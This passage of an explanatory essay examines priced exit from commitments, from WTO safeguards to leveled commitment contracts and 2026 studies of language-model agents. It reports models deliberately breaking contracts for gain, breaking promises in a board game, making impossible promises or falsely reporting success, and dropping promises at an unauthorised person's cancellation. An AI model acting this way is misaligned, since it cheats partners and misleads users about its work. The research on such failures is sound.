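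Governments' response to strict review fits both views. *The commitment/flexibility tradeoff in trade agreements* argues that WTO panels overturned so many safeguards that the clause stopped working as a safety valve, and that governments turned to antidumping, which has less rigorous requirements. They may have wanted a less costly escape or lacked a justification that would survive review.

Antidumping duties don't always survive review either. Bown (2005), in *Trade Remedies and WTO Dispute Settlement*, notes that panels found some breach of the rules in 12 of the 13 antidumping cases they decided from 1995 to 2002. Exporting countries presumably bring the cases they expect to win, so this doesn't show that most antidumping duties break the rules. They also brought only 13 antidumping disputes from 1995 to 1998, compared with the 333 measures of the first three years, so most countries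 using antidumping measures faced little risk of having to defend them before a panel.

### What would tell the two views apart?

The most informative cases are those in which a government's political need and its evidence point in different directions.

| Government's position | If a flat price limits exits | If justification limits exits |
|---|---|---|
| Strong political need, weak evidence of injury | It pays and leaves | It keeps its promise |
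| Weak political need, strong evidence of injury | It keeps its promise | It leaves |

To run this test, researchers would need a measure of political need that doesn't depend on injury, such as how close the next election is in the districts that make the product. They would also need import and employment figures from someone other than the authority that approved the safeguard.

The WTO delays retaliation for three years only when a safeguard follows an absolute rise in imports, which allows another test. If the threat of retaliation matters, these safeguards should often end at three years, and other safeguards should not. If only justification matters, there is no reason to expect the two kinds to differ in when they end.

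A third test could use the breakdown of WTO appeals after the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. The breakdown weakened the review of safeguards but left the rules on compensation unchanged. If review had been preventing abuse, the share of safeguards backed by poor evidence should have risen since then. The total number of safeguards is less informative, because genuine emergencies may have become more common.

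Limits on reuse need a separate test because they don't depend on evidence. If these limits deter governments from using a safeguard, governments should be more hesitant to use one on products whose imports surge often than on products for which another surge is unlikely.

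## What happens when software agents can pay to leave a contract?

Treaties rarely state the cost of leaving as a number, which makes its effects hard to measure. Software agents can write that number into the contract. *Advantages of a Leveled Commitment Contracting Protocol* (Sandholm and Lesser, 1996) proposed this for programs that negotiate for different owners. In a leveled commitment contract, either agent may withdraw by paying the other a penalty agreed in advance. Withdrawal ends the obligation instead of suspending it, so this isn't an escape clause in the strict sense, but the penalty still makes leaving costly.

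Sandholm and Lesser point out in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (2001) that listing every exception in advance is often impractical for software agents too. If an agent can leave by paying a penalty, the contract doesn't need such a list. The agent can also bid based on a rough estimate, do the compute-intensive calculation only if it wins, and pay to leave if the job turns out to be unprofitable.

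### Waiting for the other to leave first

In the basic model, a seller agrees to do a task for a buyer at a price $w$. Each later receives an outside offer that the other can't see. The buyer may find a cheaper seller, and the seller may find a buyer who pays more. In one version, they then decide at the same time whether to leave, and both pay if both leave.

An agent with a better offer may still hold back. If the other agent leaves, the first is free without paying anything and collects the other's penalty. Let $v$ be the buyer's outside price, $p$ its penalty and $q$ the probability that the seller leaves. A buyer that leaves always pays $p$, but leaving saves it $w - v$ only if the seller would otherwise have stayed. It therefore leaves when

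$$(1-q)(w-v) > p, \quad\text{or}\quad v < w - \frac{p}{1-q}.$$

In Sandholm and Lesser's example, the buyer's outside price is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, and the seller's outside offer anywhere between 0 and 110. The seller expects to earn 55 elsewhere and the buyer expects to pay 50, so no binding contract suits both. But they could agree on a price of 52.5 and let the buyer leave for a penalty of 26.25 and the seller for a penalty of 30. After penalties, the buyer then expects to pay about 44.9 and the seller expects to earn about 59.8, so both gain by signing.

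The seller leaves about 18 per cent of the time. A buyer with an outside price of 24 would save 28.5 by leaving, which is more than its penalty. But allowing for the chance that the seller will leave anyway reduces the expected saving to 23.4, which is less than the penalty, so the buyer stays. The buyer leaves only if its outside price is below 20.5, and the seller only if its outside offer is above 90.2. If each ignored the chance that the other would leave, the cut-offs would be 26.25 and 82.5.

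### When a penalty beats a binding contract

The waiting game makes agents keep some contracts that both would be better off ending. Even so, Sandholm and Lesser prove that for any binding contract, some leveled contract gives both agents a higher expected payoff if there is any chance that the buyer's outside price will be lower than what the seller expects to earn elsewhere. A matching condition covers the seller's side. Both results assume that outside offers are bounded.

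The proof sets the buyer's penalty equal to the seller's expected loss, which is the earlier rule that the price of exit should equal the harm. If the contract price is 60 and the seller expects to get 55 elsewhere, the penalty is 5, and the buyer leaves only when it can get the task done for less than 55.

The penalties in the example are far from the best ones. The table shows the joint gain over having no contract under other arrangements, using the same offers and price.

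| Arrangement | Buyer leaves below | Seller leaves above | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding contract | never | never | −5.0 |
| Free exit | 52.5 | 52.5 | 11.3 |
| Penalties of 26.25 and 30 | 20.5 | 90.2 | 9.9 |
| The same penalties, without the waiting game | 26.25 | 82.5 | 12.1 |
| Penalties of 11.6 and 9.4 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 13.5 |
| Ending the contract whenever this helps the two together | – | – | 15.2 |

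The waiting game costs the two agents 2.2 at the original penalties, but they can offset this loss by choosing lower penalties. Penalties of 11.6 and 9.4 with the waiting game lead to the same decisions as the best penalties without it, which are about 19.2 and 14.2. The remaining loss arises because each agent sees only its own offer. If the buyer could pay 40 elsewhere and the seller could earn 60, both would stay, although they would gain 20 together by parting.

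Free exit does surprisingly well here because neither agent spends anything in the expectation that the contract will hold, and both still have their outside offers when they decide whether to leave. Sandholm and Lesser also consider a seller that has to turn down a good offer to sign. If that seller has no alternative when the buyer leaves, each exit costs the seller more than it saves the buyer, so no penalty can improve on a binding contract.

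The order of the decisions also affects whether agents leave. If one agent must announce its decision first, the second no longer has a reason to wait, but the first becomes even more reluctant to leave. Sandholm and Lesser report that the total gain is the same under either procedure if the agents don't mind risk and choose the best price and penalties for that procedure. They still favour taking turns, because simultaneous decisions can have several self-consistent outcomes.

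When both agents in a contract expect outside offers, an agent with mistaken beliefs about the other's offers can hurt both of them by leaving at the wrong times. This risk would be smaller if the agents could read each other's code. Two agents may also get stuck in an endless loop of leaving a contract and signing an identical one. Sandholm and Lesser suggest penalties that rise over time to prevent this.

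### Who sets the penalty?

Sandholm, Sikka and Norden (1999), in *Algorithms for Optimizing Leveled Commitment Contracts*, showed how to compute when each agent will leave and which price and penalties are best. They offered the calculation as a web service and extended it to contracts between more than two agents. By 2001 Mitsubishi had used leveled commitment contracts in an electronic market for recycling construction waste in Japan.

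The calculation requires knowing how likely each outside offer is, and a market's designer usually doesn't know this. *Negotiation Over Decommitment Penalty* (An and Lesser, 2011) instead lets the agents bargain over the price and the penalty together. In simulated markets with many agents, negotiated penalties led to higher total payoffs than fixed penalties or penalties set as a percentage of the price, even though each agent proposes the contract that is best for itself rather than for the two together.

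A third option is to calculate the penalty after the breach, as courts do. *Designing Electronic Markets for Defeasible-based Contractual Agents* (Groza, 2013) builds several legal rules for doing this into a simulated market. Suppose a buyer values a good at 15 and has agreed to pay 12. If the seller breaks the contract, "expectation damages" give the buyer the 3 it would have gained. "Reliance damages" repay only what the buyer has lost by relying on the contract, so they are zero if it has spent nothing. Expectation damages measure the harm correctly, but calculating them requires knowing what the good is worth to the buyer. Groza's market gets this value from an auction in which agents do best by bidding honestly.

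### Contracts that change the agents' rewards

In 2022, Phillip Christoffersen, Andreas Haupt and colleagues revived the idea in research on reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error from numerical rewards. They let agents sign formal contracts that transfer reward between them when one takes a specified action.

For example, an agent might have to give its neighbour 5 each time it pollutes a river. The transfer works like an exit fee that compensates the other party, and the agent can't refuse to pay because the software makes the transfer automatically.

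Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* that the agents in these contracts bargained over only one number, with the other terms fixed. Agents built on large language models can write their own terms in ordinary language, and in 2026 two research groups tested how well they do it.

### Language models as suppliers and customers

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026) introduces a test called ContractSim. In its main setting, a caterer and a customer have up to 50 rounds to agree on prices, deliveries and payments for pizza, pasta and soup. They then carry out the contract over 11 weeks, alternating between payment and production. Only the caterer sees what ingredients cost, how much of each order arrives and how much spoils. The caterer and customer can't renegotiate the contract,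 and nobody enforces it.

Three models (Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol) negotiated in all nine pairings, in six versions of the setting. They reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations. In the four versions with little or no uncertainty, every pairing's contracts benefited both sides on average. In the hardest version, with high uncertainty and a customer who places a low value on the food, this was true of only three of the nine pairings. A simple program that gradually lowers its demands found mutually beneficial contracts even in that version.

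The models never added a contingency clause unless the instructions encouraged it. ContractSim supports clauses that let the caterer substitute another dish, make up a shortfall later or accept a lower next payment. The best contracts with such clauses were worth more than the best ones without them. But when Sajja and Zimmermann prompted the models to include contingency clauses, they did little to make the contracts easier to fulfil.

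In a separate test of compliance, the models received 180 ready-made contracts and a programmed partner that kept its side unless the model broke the contract first. The models did so in 16 to 90 per cent of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6-Sol had the highest rate as a customer, and typically withheld the last payment once all the food had arrived. This brought its average payoff to 366, compared with 344 for a benchmark program that keeps its promises. Claude Opus 5 broke 42 per cent of its contracts as a caterer. In one case it delivered until the remaining payments no longer covered its ingredients, then stopped, judging that losing the payments would cost less than continuing.

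Breaches were about as common in contracts that were easy to fulfil as in difficult ones, so difficulty doesn't explain them. A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning classed 94 per cent of the customers' breaches and 56 per cent of the caterers' as deliberate.

Sajja and Zimmermann had told the models only to maximise their own payoff. A self-enforcing agreement with a known last period unravels, as in the earlier tariff example. When the last payment is due, the customer has no future deliveries to lose, so the theory predicts that a selfish customer will withhold it. These breach rates therefore reflect the instructions and the missing enforcement more than how the models would treat a contract with a price on exit.

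Breaches fell sharply, to between 2.8 and 13.1 per cent, when the prompt forbade the models to break the contract first or told them that they would deal with the same partner again. Payoffs also fell. With both additions to the prompt, customers earned roughly what the benchmark program earned, so they mostly gave up money they had been taking from their partners. Caterers earned much less than the benchmark caterer, which also keeps its promises, so honesty alone can't explain the gap. The models probably planned their purchases less well.

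### A prohibitive price

Wyse and colleagues use a board game called CT-Bench. Two players cross a four-by-four grid of mostly red and blue squares, giving up a chip of the square's colour at each step. One player starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue ones, and each also has two green chips, for the start and the goal. A player scores only by reaching the goal, which earns 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left.

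The players can promise to pay for each other's steps and then break those promises. Six models played against copies of themselves on 80 boards. On half of the boards only one player needed help, and on the rest either both did or neither did. Without a contract, the players broke 32 per cent of their promises on average, from 1 per cent for Haiku-4.5 to 94 per cent for Qwen-3-30B. All six models date from 2025, so the rates may not hold for newer ones.

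Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate one of three kinds of contract before the game.

| Contract | What the players agree | How it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Coded tile contract | Who pays for which squares | Software moves the chips |
| Natural-language tile contract | The same, recorded only as a conversation | Another model reads the conversation at each turn and decides |
| Coded points contract | How many points a player hands over if it reaches the goal | Software moves the points at the end |

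The coded tile contract worked best, raising the players' joint score from 77 to 89 per cent of the maximum. On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal in 79 per cent of games, compared with 61 per cent without a contract.

The natural-language version lowered that figure to 46 per cent, although it covered about as many squares as the other version. Both kinds of contract usually covered fewer squares than the players needed, so the players still had to trade during the game. With a natural-language contract, they proposed less than half as many of these trades, and often gave the contract as the reason. An incomplete contract can therefore do harm if the parties treat it as complete.

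When only one player needed help, that player scored 68 per cent more with a binding, coded tile contract. The stronger player made no significant gain, so the contract didn't lead the models to share the benefit.

A player can't refuse a transfer it has agreed to in a coded tile contract. It can break the contract only by running out of the right chips, and its score then drops to zero. A player that takes the shortest route finishes with 70 points, and keeping a chip is worth 5, so a player that breaks the contract can lose 14 times what the chip is worth. The partner receives none of the lost points. The experiment compares promises that a player can break without penalty with promises that it can break only by losing its whole score, and doesn't test any penalty in between.

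### Paying after the damage

*From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, November 2026) does let agents compensate for a broken promise, but only afterwards. Two copies of a model are told how a round of the Prisoner's Dilemma supposedly went. Each may apologise and, in the second experiment, also compensate the other by taking over some of its penalty points. Each then sees what the other has offered and chooses whether to cooperate in a further round.

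The table covers the cases where one agent had cheated a cooperative partner, with 30 trials per model.

| Model | Trials with compensation | Average amount paid | Both cooperated afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 | 4.4 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 5.0 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 | 3.7 | 21% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 | 3.5 | 3% |

Averaged over the three versions of the game, an agent that cheats gains 3 points and its partner loses 7. GPT-5.5 and Mistral, which almost always paid, gave up between these two amounts. If they had owed that much from the start, cheating would not have been worthwhile on average.

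Payment did not reliably restore cooperation in these trials, although that is its purpose in an escape clause. After Mistral paid, it cooperated in 60 per cent of trials, but its partner cooperated in only 3 per cent. Claude and its partner both cooperated in 9 of the 16 trials in which Claude apologised without paying, and in 3 of the 14 in which it paid. These numbers are small, and the models chose when to pay, so the results don't show that payment reduced cooperation. Also, unlike a party to an escape clause, the partner had never agreed to accept payment as settling the matter.

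### Where a priced exit would help

None of the three 2026 experiments lets an agent pay an agreed price and leave.

| Experiment | What an agent loses by breaking its promise | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| ContractSim | Its partner's cooperation in the remaining weeks | Nobody |
| CT-Bench, coded tile contract | Its entire score | Nobody |
| Apology study | Whatever it decides to pay afterwards | The injured agent |

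Wyse and colleagues leave penalties for defection and renegotiation to future work. ContractSim's clause for a lower next payment comes closest to a price for leaving, and the cost figures in ContractSim's hardest version suggest how a real price might work. In that version, a portion of pasta is worth $6 to the customer. Mozzarella costs $1 or $3 and basil $1 or $2, all equally likely, and on average about three-quarters of each order arrives. When both ingredients are expensive, which happens in a quarter of weeks, the ingredients for one portion cost about $6.67. In those weeks, the customer and the caterer are better off overall if the caterer makes only the minimum the customer needs.

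Suppose the contract price is $5 for a portion of pasta worth $6 to the customer. The customer then loses $1 whenever the caterer skips a portion and isn't paid for it. With a fee of $1 per missing portion, the caterer would skip the pasta in the expensive weeks, when making it would lose $1.67, and deliver in all other weeks, when it would lose at most $0.33. If the clause only cancelled the $5 payment, exit would be free, and the caterer would also skip pasta that costs $5.33 to make, even though it is worth $6.

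In another version of the setting, the customer values the pasta at $10, so it is worth making whatever the ingredients cost, and a priced exit adds nothing. A priced exit also wouldn't help with the customer's most common breach, withholding the last payment. That breach moves money from one side to the other without creating any gain, so the right remedy is to secure the payment, for instance with a deposit. To test a priced exit, researchers would therefore have to measure what the two sides earn together, because a lower breach rate could also mean that the caterer is making pasta that costs more than it is worth to the customer.

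## Do AI agents that can verify each other need a price on exit?

In the ContractSim example, the customer needed a $1 fee because only the caterer knew what the ingredients cost. If the customer could read the caterer's purchase records, the contract could excuse the caterer whenever a portion cost more than $6 to make. The caterer would skip the same portions as before and pay no fee.

The general argument that AI agents don't need a price on exit follows the same reasoning. Agreements need a price because parties can hide whether they face an emergency. AI agents may be able to show each other their code, their records and even their reasoning, which governments can't do. They could then write contracts that allow free exit in a real emergency and no exit otherwise, so honest agents would no longer have to pay to prove their honesty.

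### Programs that read each other

In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, selfish players defect because they have no future cooperation to lose. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) builds on a solution that Moshe Tennenholtz found in 2004. Each player submits a program that reads the other's code, then cooperates if the two codes are identical and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, both cooperate, and if one switches to a different program, the other's program defects. This pair of programs is an example of a program equilibrium, and it works no matter how little the players care about the future.

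One extra space in the code would break it, though. Caspar Oesterheld's 2019 version depends on the other program's behaviour instead. With a small probability $\varepsilon$ the program cooperates unconditionally, and otherwise it simulates the other program and copies what that program would do against it. Two such programs simulate each other until one simulation cooperates unconditionally, and then each program above it in the chain copies that cooperation. With $\varepsilon$ at 1 per cent, this takes about 100 nested simulations on average.

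DiGiovanni and Clifton add private information. Their programs disclose it only to programs that will disclose theirs in return and follow an agreed plan, and punish any others. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that players can then sustain any feasible outcome that gives each at least what it could expect under punishment. In an earlier theorem by Françoise Forges, which did not include disclosure, the outcome also had to be incentive compatible.

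Dropping that requirement makes free exit possible. In the earlier trade example, a government that could gain 3 by inventing a crisis would have to show its true circumstances first. But the theorem covers many outcomes, so the agents still have to settle on one.

Programs that simulate each other sometimes cooperate unconditionally, so a cheat can also gain a little. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's practical version, the gain is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^{-2}-1$ times the largest payoff in the game. This limit is about 2 per cent of that payoff when $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and 11 per cent when it is 0.05.

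### What code cannot show

Suppose a delivery agent's code suspends a contract only if its owner's warehouse floods. The partner can verify this rule by reading the code. But the report of a flood comes from the owner, or from a sensor the owner controls, and the code doesn't show whether the report is true. DiGiovanni and Clifton's theorem avoids this problem by assuming that players can withhold private information but can't disclose anything false. That assumption is reasonable for information about an agent's remaining computing budget, but much less so for information about how badly the owner needs the money.

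Records help less if the agent chooses which ones to show. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, study a sender who publicly commits to one experiment but can privately run more and reveal only some of the results. The sender does worse than if it could commit to running no others, provided that the receiver is unsure enough how many more it can run and that the sender could gain by being selective. For example, if a demand forecast wrongly shows an emergency in one run out of ten, an agent that secretly runs it ten times has a 65 per cent chance of getting at least one alarming forecast to show its partner.

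Transparency also doesn't help agents list events that nobody foresaw. They could write a general test, such as "leave if staying would hurt me more than leaving would hurt you", but they would then have to agree on how large each harm was when something new happened. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) propose a simpler contract, in which agents agree once, before the game, to transfer shares of their future rewards to each other.

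Sharing rewards can replace both the list of emergencies and the price. Suppose each of two agents keeps a share $s$ of its own reward and gives the rest to the other. If one gains $b$ by leaving and thereby costs the other $h$, its own total changes by $sb-(1-s)h$, so it leaves when

$$b > \frac{1-s}{s}\,h.$$

If each agent keeps half, it leaves exactly when $b > h$, which is the efficient rule. Willis and colleagues look for the largest share that agents can keep while still choosing to cooperate. With a harm of 5 and an ordinary temptation of 3, that share is five-eighths. At that share, the agents would leave whenever temptation exceeded 3, although leaving is efficient only when it exceeds 5.

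This scheme needs an accurate measure of each agent's reward, but no proof of an emergency. If part of the gain from leaving goes to an owner in a form the partner can't see, the hidden information problem returns.

### When disclosure is dangerous

DiGiovanni and Clifton describe two countries on the verge of war over a territory. The first doesn't know whether the second is weak or strong. Suppose the second would win with probability 0.3 if weak and 0.7 if strong, and fighting costs each side 0.1 of the territory's value. A weak country would accept an offer of 0.2, while a strong one would need at least 0.6. If the first country thinks the chance that the second is strong is below two-thirds, its best choice is to offer 0.2 and risk a war.

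A strong opponent could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but the inspectors would also discover a weak point in its defences. The first country would then offer 0.6, which is no better than what the opponent expected from fighting, and attack the weak point. So the opponent keeps the inspectors out, and the two countries fight. With conditional disclosure, the opponent could admit inspectors only if the first country's program had committed to offering 0.7 and leaving the weak point alone. Each side would then gain 0.1 compared with war.

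Sharing source code can defeat this arrangement, because the code may contain the information the agent wants to disclose selectively. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping private facts in a separate module. Copies of the agents could also inspect each other in a sealed environment that deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out anything it shouldn't.

Being able to prove what it knows can hurt an agent, even one with nothing bad to hide. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) considers cases in which the other side, once it knows the truth, would leave the informed party with no gain from the deal. It shows that in some equilibria the informed party may then be worse off than if it had no evidence to disclose. A buyer's agent that can show a seller its budget may face this problem, since the seller may take a refusal as a sign that the budget is large.

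Delaying verification can protect some information. *Self-Revealing Renegotiation* (Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz, 2026) describes a scheme that keeps messages private while the parties might renegotiate and makes them verifiable only when the contract takes effect. In a standard model where the parties are tempted to renegotiate, this fully removes the threat to the original terms.

Verification also takes resources and can produce errors, so agents may still need a penalty for rejected claims, as governments do when their dispute panel is imperfect. Verifying AI agents is also difficult because an agent has to prove that the code it shared is the code it runs, and much of its behaviour may depend on the weights of a neural network. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that independently trained agents will understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinate. *Learning to Negotiate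 via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) also describes revealing source code as potentially impractical.

### Who bears the loss from a justified exit?

Suppose the agents can verify every crisis. In a crisis, an agent would lose 8 by keeping its promise, while its partner would lose 5 if the agent left, so leaving is efficient. One agent has a crisis in 20 per cent of periods and the other in 5 per cent.

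| Rule | Crisis-prone agent's gain per period | Steadier agent's gain per period |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody may leave | 0 | 0 |
| Free exit in a verified crisis | 1.35 | −0.60 |
| Exit in a crisis for a payment of 5 | 0.60 | 0.15 |

Free exit produces the same joint gain as paid exit, but the agent that has fewer crises would prefer a rigid promise to free exit. A fixed payment at signing could compensate that agent if both agents knew how often each would have a crisis. If they don't know, they can use a payment at each exit instead, because the total each agent pays then adjusts to how often it exits.

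The payment also gives the crisis-prone agent a reason to prevent emergencies. Suppose spending 0.3 per period on spare capacity would halve their frequency and save its partner 0.5. With free exit, the agent would gain nothing from this spending, because its partner bears the harm. With a payment of 5, the agent would save 0.5 by spending 0.3. So verification removes the need for a price to test honesty, but these other reasons for a price remain.

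Calculating the right payments may be hard in larger games. Sauerberg and Oesterheld find that when a leader can commit to payments that depend on the outcome, computing its best commitment is quick in some kinds of game but NP-hard in others, which means no known method is fast in every case.

### Races to commit

Reliable commitments can also make matters worse. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and the first to throw out the steering wheel forces the other to swerve. If both throw out their wheels before seeing what the other has done, they crash. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that AI agents could face strong pressure to bind themselves early, before they have thought enough about the consequences. An agent that can rewrite its own code could make such a commitment far more easily than a person.

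Even agents that only want to resist bullying could come into conflict, because they may disagree about what is fair. Suppose that if one agent gets $u$ from a deal, the other can get at most $1-u^2$. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of their gains, gives the first agent 0.58 and the second 0.67. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could get, gives both 0.62. If the first has committed to accept no less than 0.62 and the second no less than 0.67, no deal satisfies both.

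*Boomerang*, a proposal for defusing commitment races, uses a version of Chicken in which each driver loses 100 in a crash. A driver who swerves alone loses 20, and the other gains 10. If both have committed to driving straight, either would pay up to 80 to leave the commitment and swerve. But a driver with an exit priced below 80 can't use the commitment to intimidate a rival, because a rival who also commits can expect that driver to pay and swerve. If the price is above 80, the commitment can intimidate a rival again, but nobody uses the exit. If both drivers have exits priced below 80, each may wait for the other to leave first, as agents do in leveled commitment contracts.

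Weakening a threat of this kind is often good for everyone. Under the earlier rule, the price of exit should equal the harm it causes, so backing out of a threat should be free because it helps the other side. But agents also use threats to deter cheating. The programs in a program equilibrium cooperate because cheating is certain to be punished, and a low price for backing out of that punishment would undo the cooperation. Agents therefore need to price exits from promises and punishments differently from exits from demands.

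*Boomerang* instead proposes free exit for a limited time. Agents can revoke any commitment within a fixed period, and the agent whose commitment becomes final later can make its decision depend on the earlier one. In the example, the second driver can then swerve if the first stays committed. A further rule lets them bargain, so that both stop and the second pays the first 1. One commenter objected that a revocable commitment is not a commitment, and that whoever commits first would use an irrevocable method instead. The author concedes that getting everyone to use the same system would be the hardest part.

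Agents may not want to verify each other during a race to commit. DiGiovanni points out in *A high-level model of AI bargaining* that an agent may avoid learning about its rival's commitments, to show that an early demand can't influence it. If the rival does the same, they may lock in incompatible demands even though each could have read the other's code.

People still disagree about how serious the problem is. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed a solution in April 2025, but within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The author now defends only the weaker claim that the solution keeps a small overlap between commitments from escalating into disaster.

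Delaying all commitments can also mean losing good deals. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some deals benefit both sides only while neither knows how the future will turn out. Suppose one of two agents will end up with 10 and the other with nothing, and each is equally likely to be the winner. They may gladly agree in advance to split the 10, but once they know who has it, the winner has no reason to share. An escape clause therefore shouldn't treat verified good fortune as an emergency that lets the winner leave without penalty.

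### Renegotiation as an alternative

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced safe Pareto improvements, another way to limit the damage from incompatible commitments. They change how agents bargain so that every agent does at least as well as before, whatever the agents' original strategies were.

DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, gives the example of two AIs that each lock in a demand for 60 per cent of a resource before learning that the other has done the same. They could agree in advance to settle such a deadlock with a simulated war and honour its result. If each has an even chance of winning everything, and would lose the equivalent of 20 per cent of the resource by fighting a real war, each expects 30 per cent from a real war and 50 per cent from a simulated one.

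This safety net could encourage tougher bargaining. An AI that would have accepted 40 per cent to avoid a real war may hold out if it expects to get 50 per cent when bargaining fails. The agents therefore have to bargain as if the war would be real, and each needs a way to verify that the other is doing so.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, examine when agents would want such an arrangement. In one of their examples, two AI assistants schedule a meeting. Each gets 3 from its favourite slot and 1 from either the other's favourite or a third slot, but both get nothing if they fail to agree, as happens when each insists on its favourite. A renegotiation program first works out what the two original programs would do. If they would clash and both programs accept the third slot as a fallback, it switches to that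 slot. Otherwise it keeps its original choice.

Agreeing on a fallback could restart the same dispute, so DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program specify a set of acceptable outcomes that depends on the other's program. Under their assumptions, each agent gets at least the lowest payoff it could receive in any efficient outcome. In the example this is 1, the same as if it had given in to the other's demand. The guarantee is modest, since the third slot gives the two agents 2 in total and either agent's favourite would give them 4.

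The result assumes that agents choose their programs independently, can verify how the other's program would have responded to different programs, and don't expect punishment for being willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni wants to relax these assumptions and notes that one of the 2024 algorithms offers its fallback too freely, which encourages other agents to exploit it. An agent may also refuse renegotiation to signal that it is aggressive, another obstacle listed on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page.

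Renegotiation helps agents whose demands clash more than it helps an agent that made a sensible promise and then faced an emergency its partner can't verify. That partner still has no reason to release the agent from its promise without compensation.

### What would a price mean to an agent?

A fine on the owner's account deters an agent only if the agent's objective includes the owner's money. A waiting period or a bad reputation does little to deter an agent whose developer is about to replace it or can give it a new identity. A deposit is safer for the partner because it remains available whatever happens to the agent.

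Developers could also subtract a penalty for exiting from the agent's training reward. Like Obstfeld's personal cost to a policymaker, this could deter exits without destroying anything of value. But an owner that profits from exits could retrain the agent without the penalty, so the partner would need to verify the agent again each time it changed. Charging the owner avoids this problem and gives the owner a reason to supervise the agent.

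A price also fails if somebody can cancel the promise without paying. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests this in simulated workplace chats where an assistant promises one person to do something, such as book a room, and someone later cancels the request. Under the paper's rule, only the person owed the promise can release the assistant from it, unless that person or the operator's policy authorises someone else, so a manager can't do so by rank alone.

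Without a stated policy, GPT-6.1 Sol dropped the promise in 83 per cent of runs when a colleague directly cancelled it and in every run when the manager cancelled it. Qwen3.5-9B, a smaller model, made the opposite mistake and carried out the promise in 69 per cent of runs after the person it was owed to had cancelled it, often because it lost track of the cancellation. Under an exit fee, an owner could exploit the first mistake by having a colleague cancel the promise. The second mistake could lead an agent to perform a contract that its partner had already ended.

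A one-paragraph policy largely stopped GPT-6.1 Sol from obeying the wrong people but didn't stop the smaller models from forgetting. A ledger in which the agent recorded its own promises eliminated the forgetting in four of the five models tested with it. GPT-6 Luna handled 83 per cent of cases correctly with both the ledger and the policy, up from 49 per cent with the policy alone.

AI agents may make promises that are impossible from the start, as when a chatbot that runs only when its user writes promises to send a reminder tomorrow. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 293 requests of this kind. With no tools and no information about their own limits, four small open-weight models made an impossible promise or falsely reported success in 45.9 per cent of responses, compared with 4.4 per cent for GPT-6.1 Sol.

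An exit fee might compensate the user, but it wouldn't deter a model that is unaware it can't keep its promise. The agent's tools and settings already determine whether it can keep the promise, so a partner can check this before signing. In the experiment, a program that checked each reply and had the model rewrite faulty ones removed more failures than a list of instructions did. With the program, the models also refused fewer requests they could have fulfilled.

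The right mechanism thus depends on what the agents can observe about each other.

| What the other agents can observe | Mechanism that fits | Role of a price on exit |
|---|---|---|
| The emergency, reliably and safely | Contingent contract | Shares losses and encourages prevention |
| The emergency, but seeing it exposes the agent | Disclosure only to programs committed not to misuse it | The same, if the safeguards hold |
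| The emergency, at a cost or with errors | A check on claims | Penalises rejected claims |
| The agent's code, but not the facts it acts on | Exit for a payment equal to the harm | Separates large needs from small ones |
| The harm from an event nobody foresaw | Paid exit, then new terms | Limits losses until the agents renegotiate |
| Only the agent's action, with no way to collect a payment | A ceiling, a forbidden range or a waiting period | None, because the limits replace it |
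| Incompatible demands, after both agents have committed | A provisional period or a renegotiation program | Weakens the demands, and useful threats too |
| Who cancelled the promise | A ledger and a rule on who may release it | Works only if others can't cancel for free |
| The agent's tools and settings | A check before signing | Compensates for failure but doesn't prevent it |
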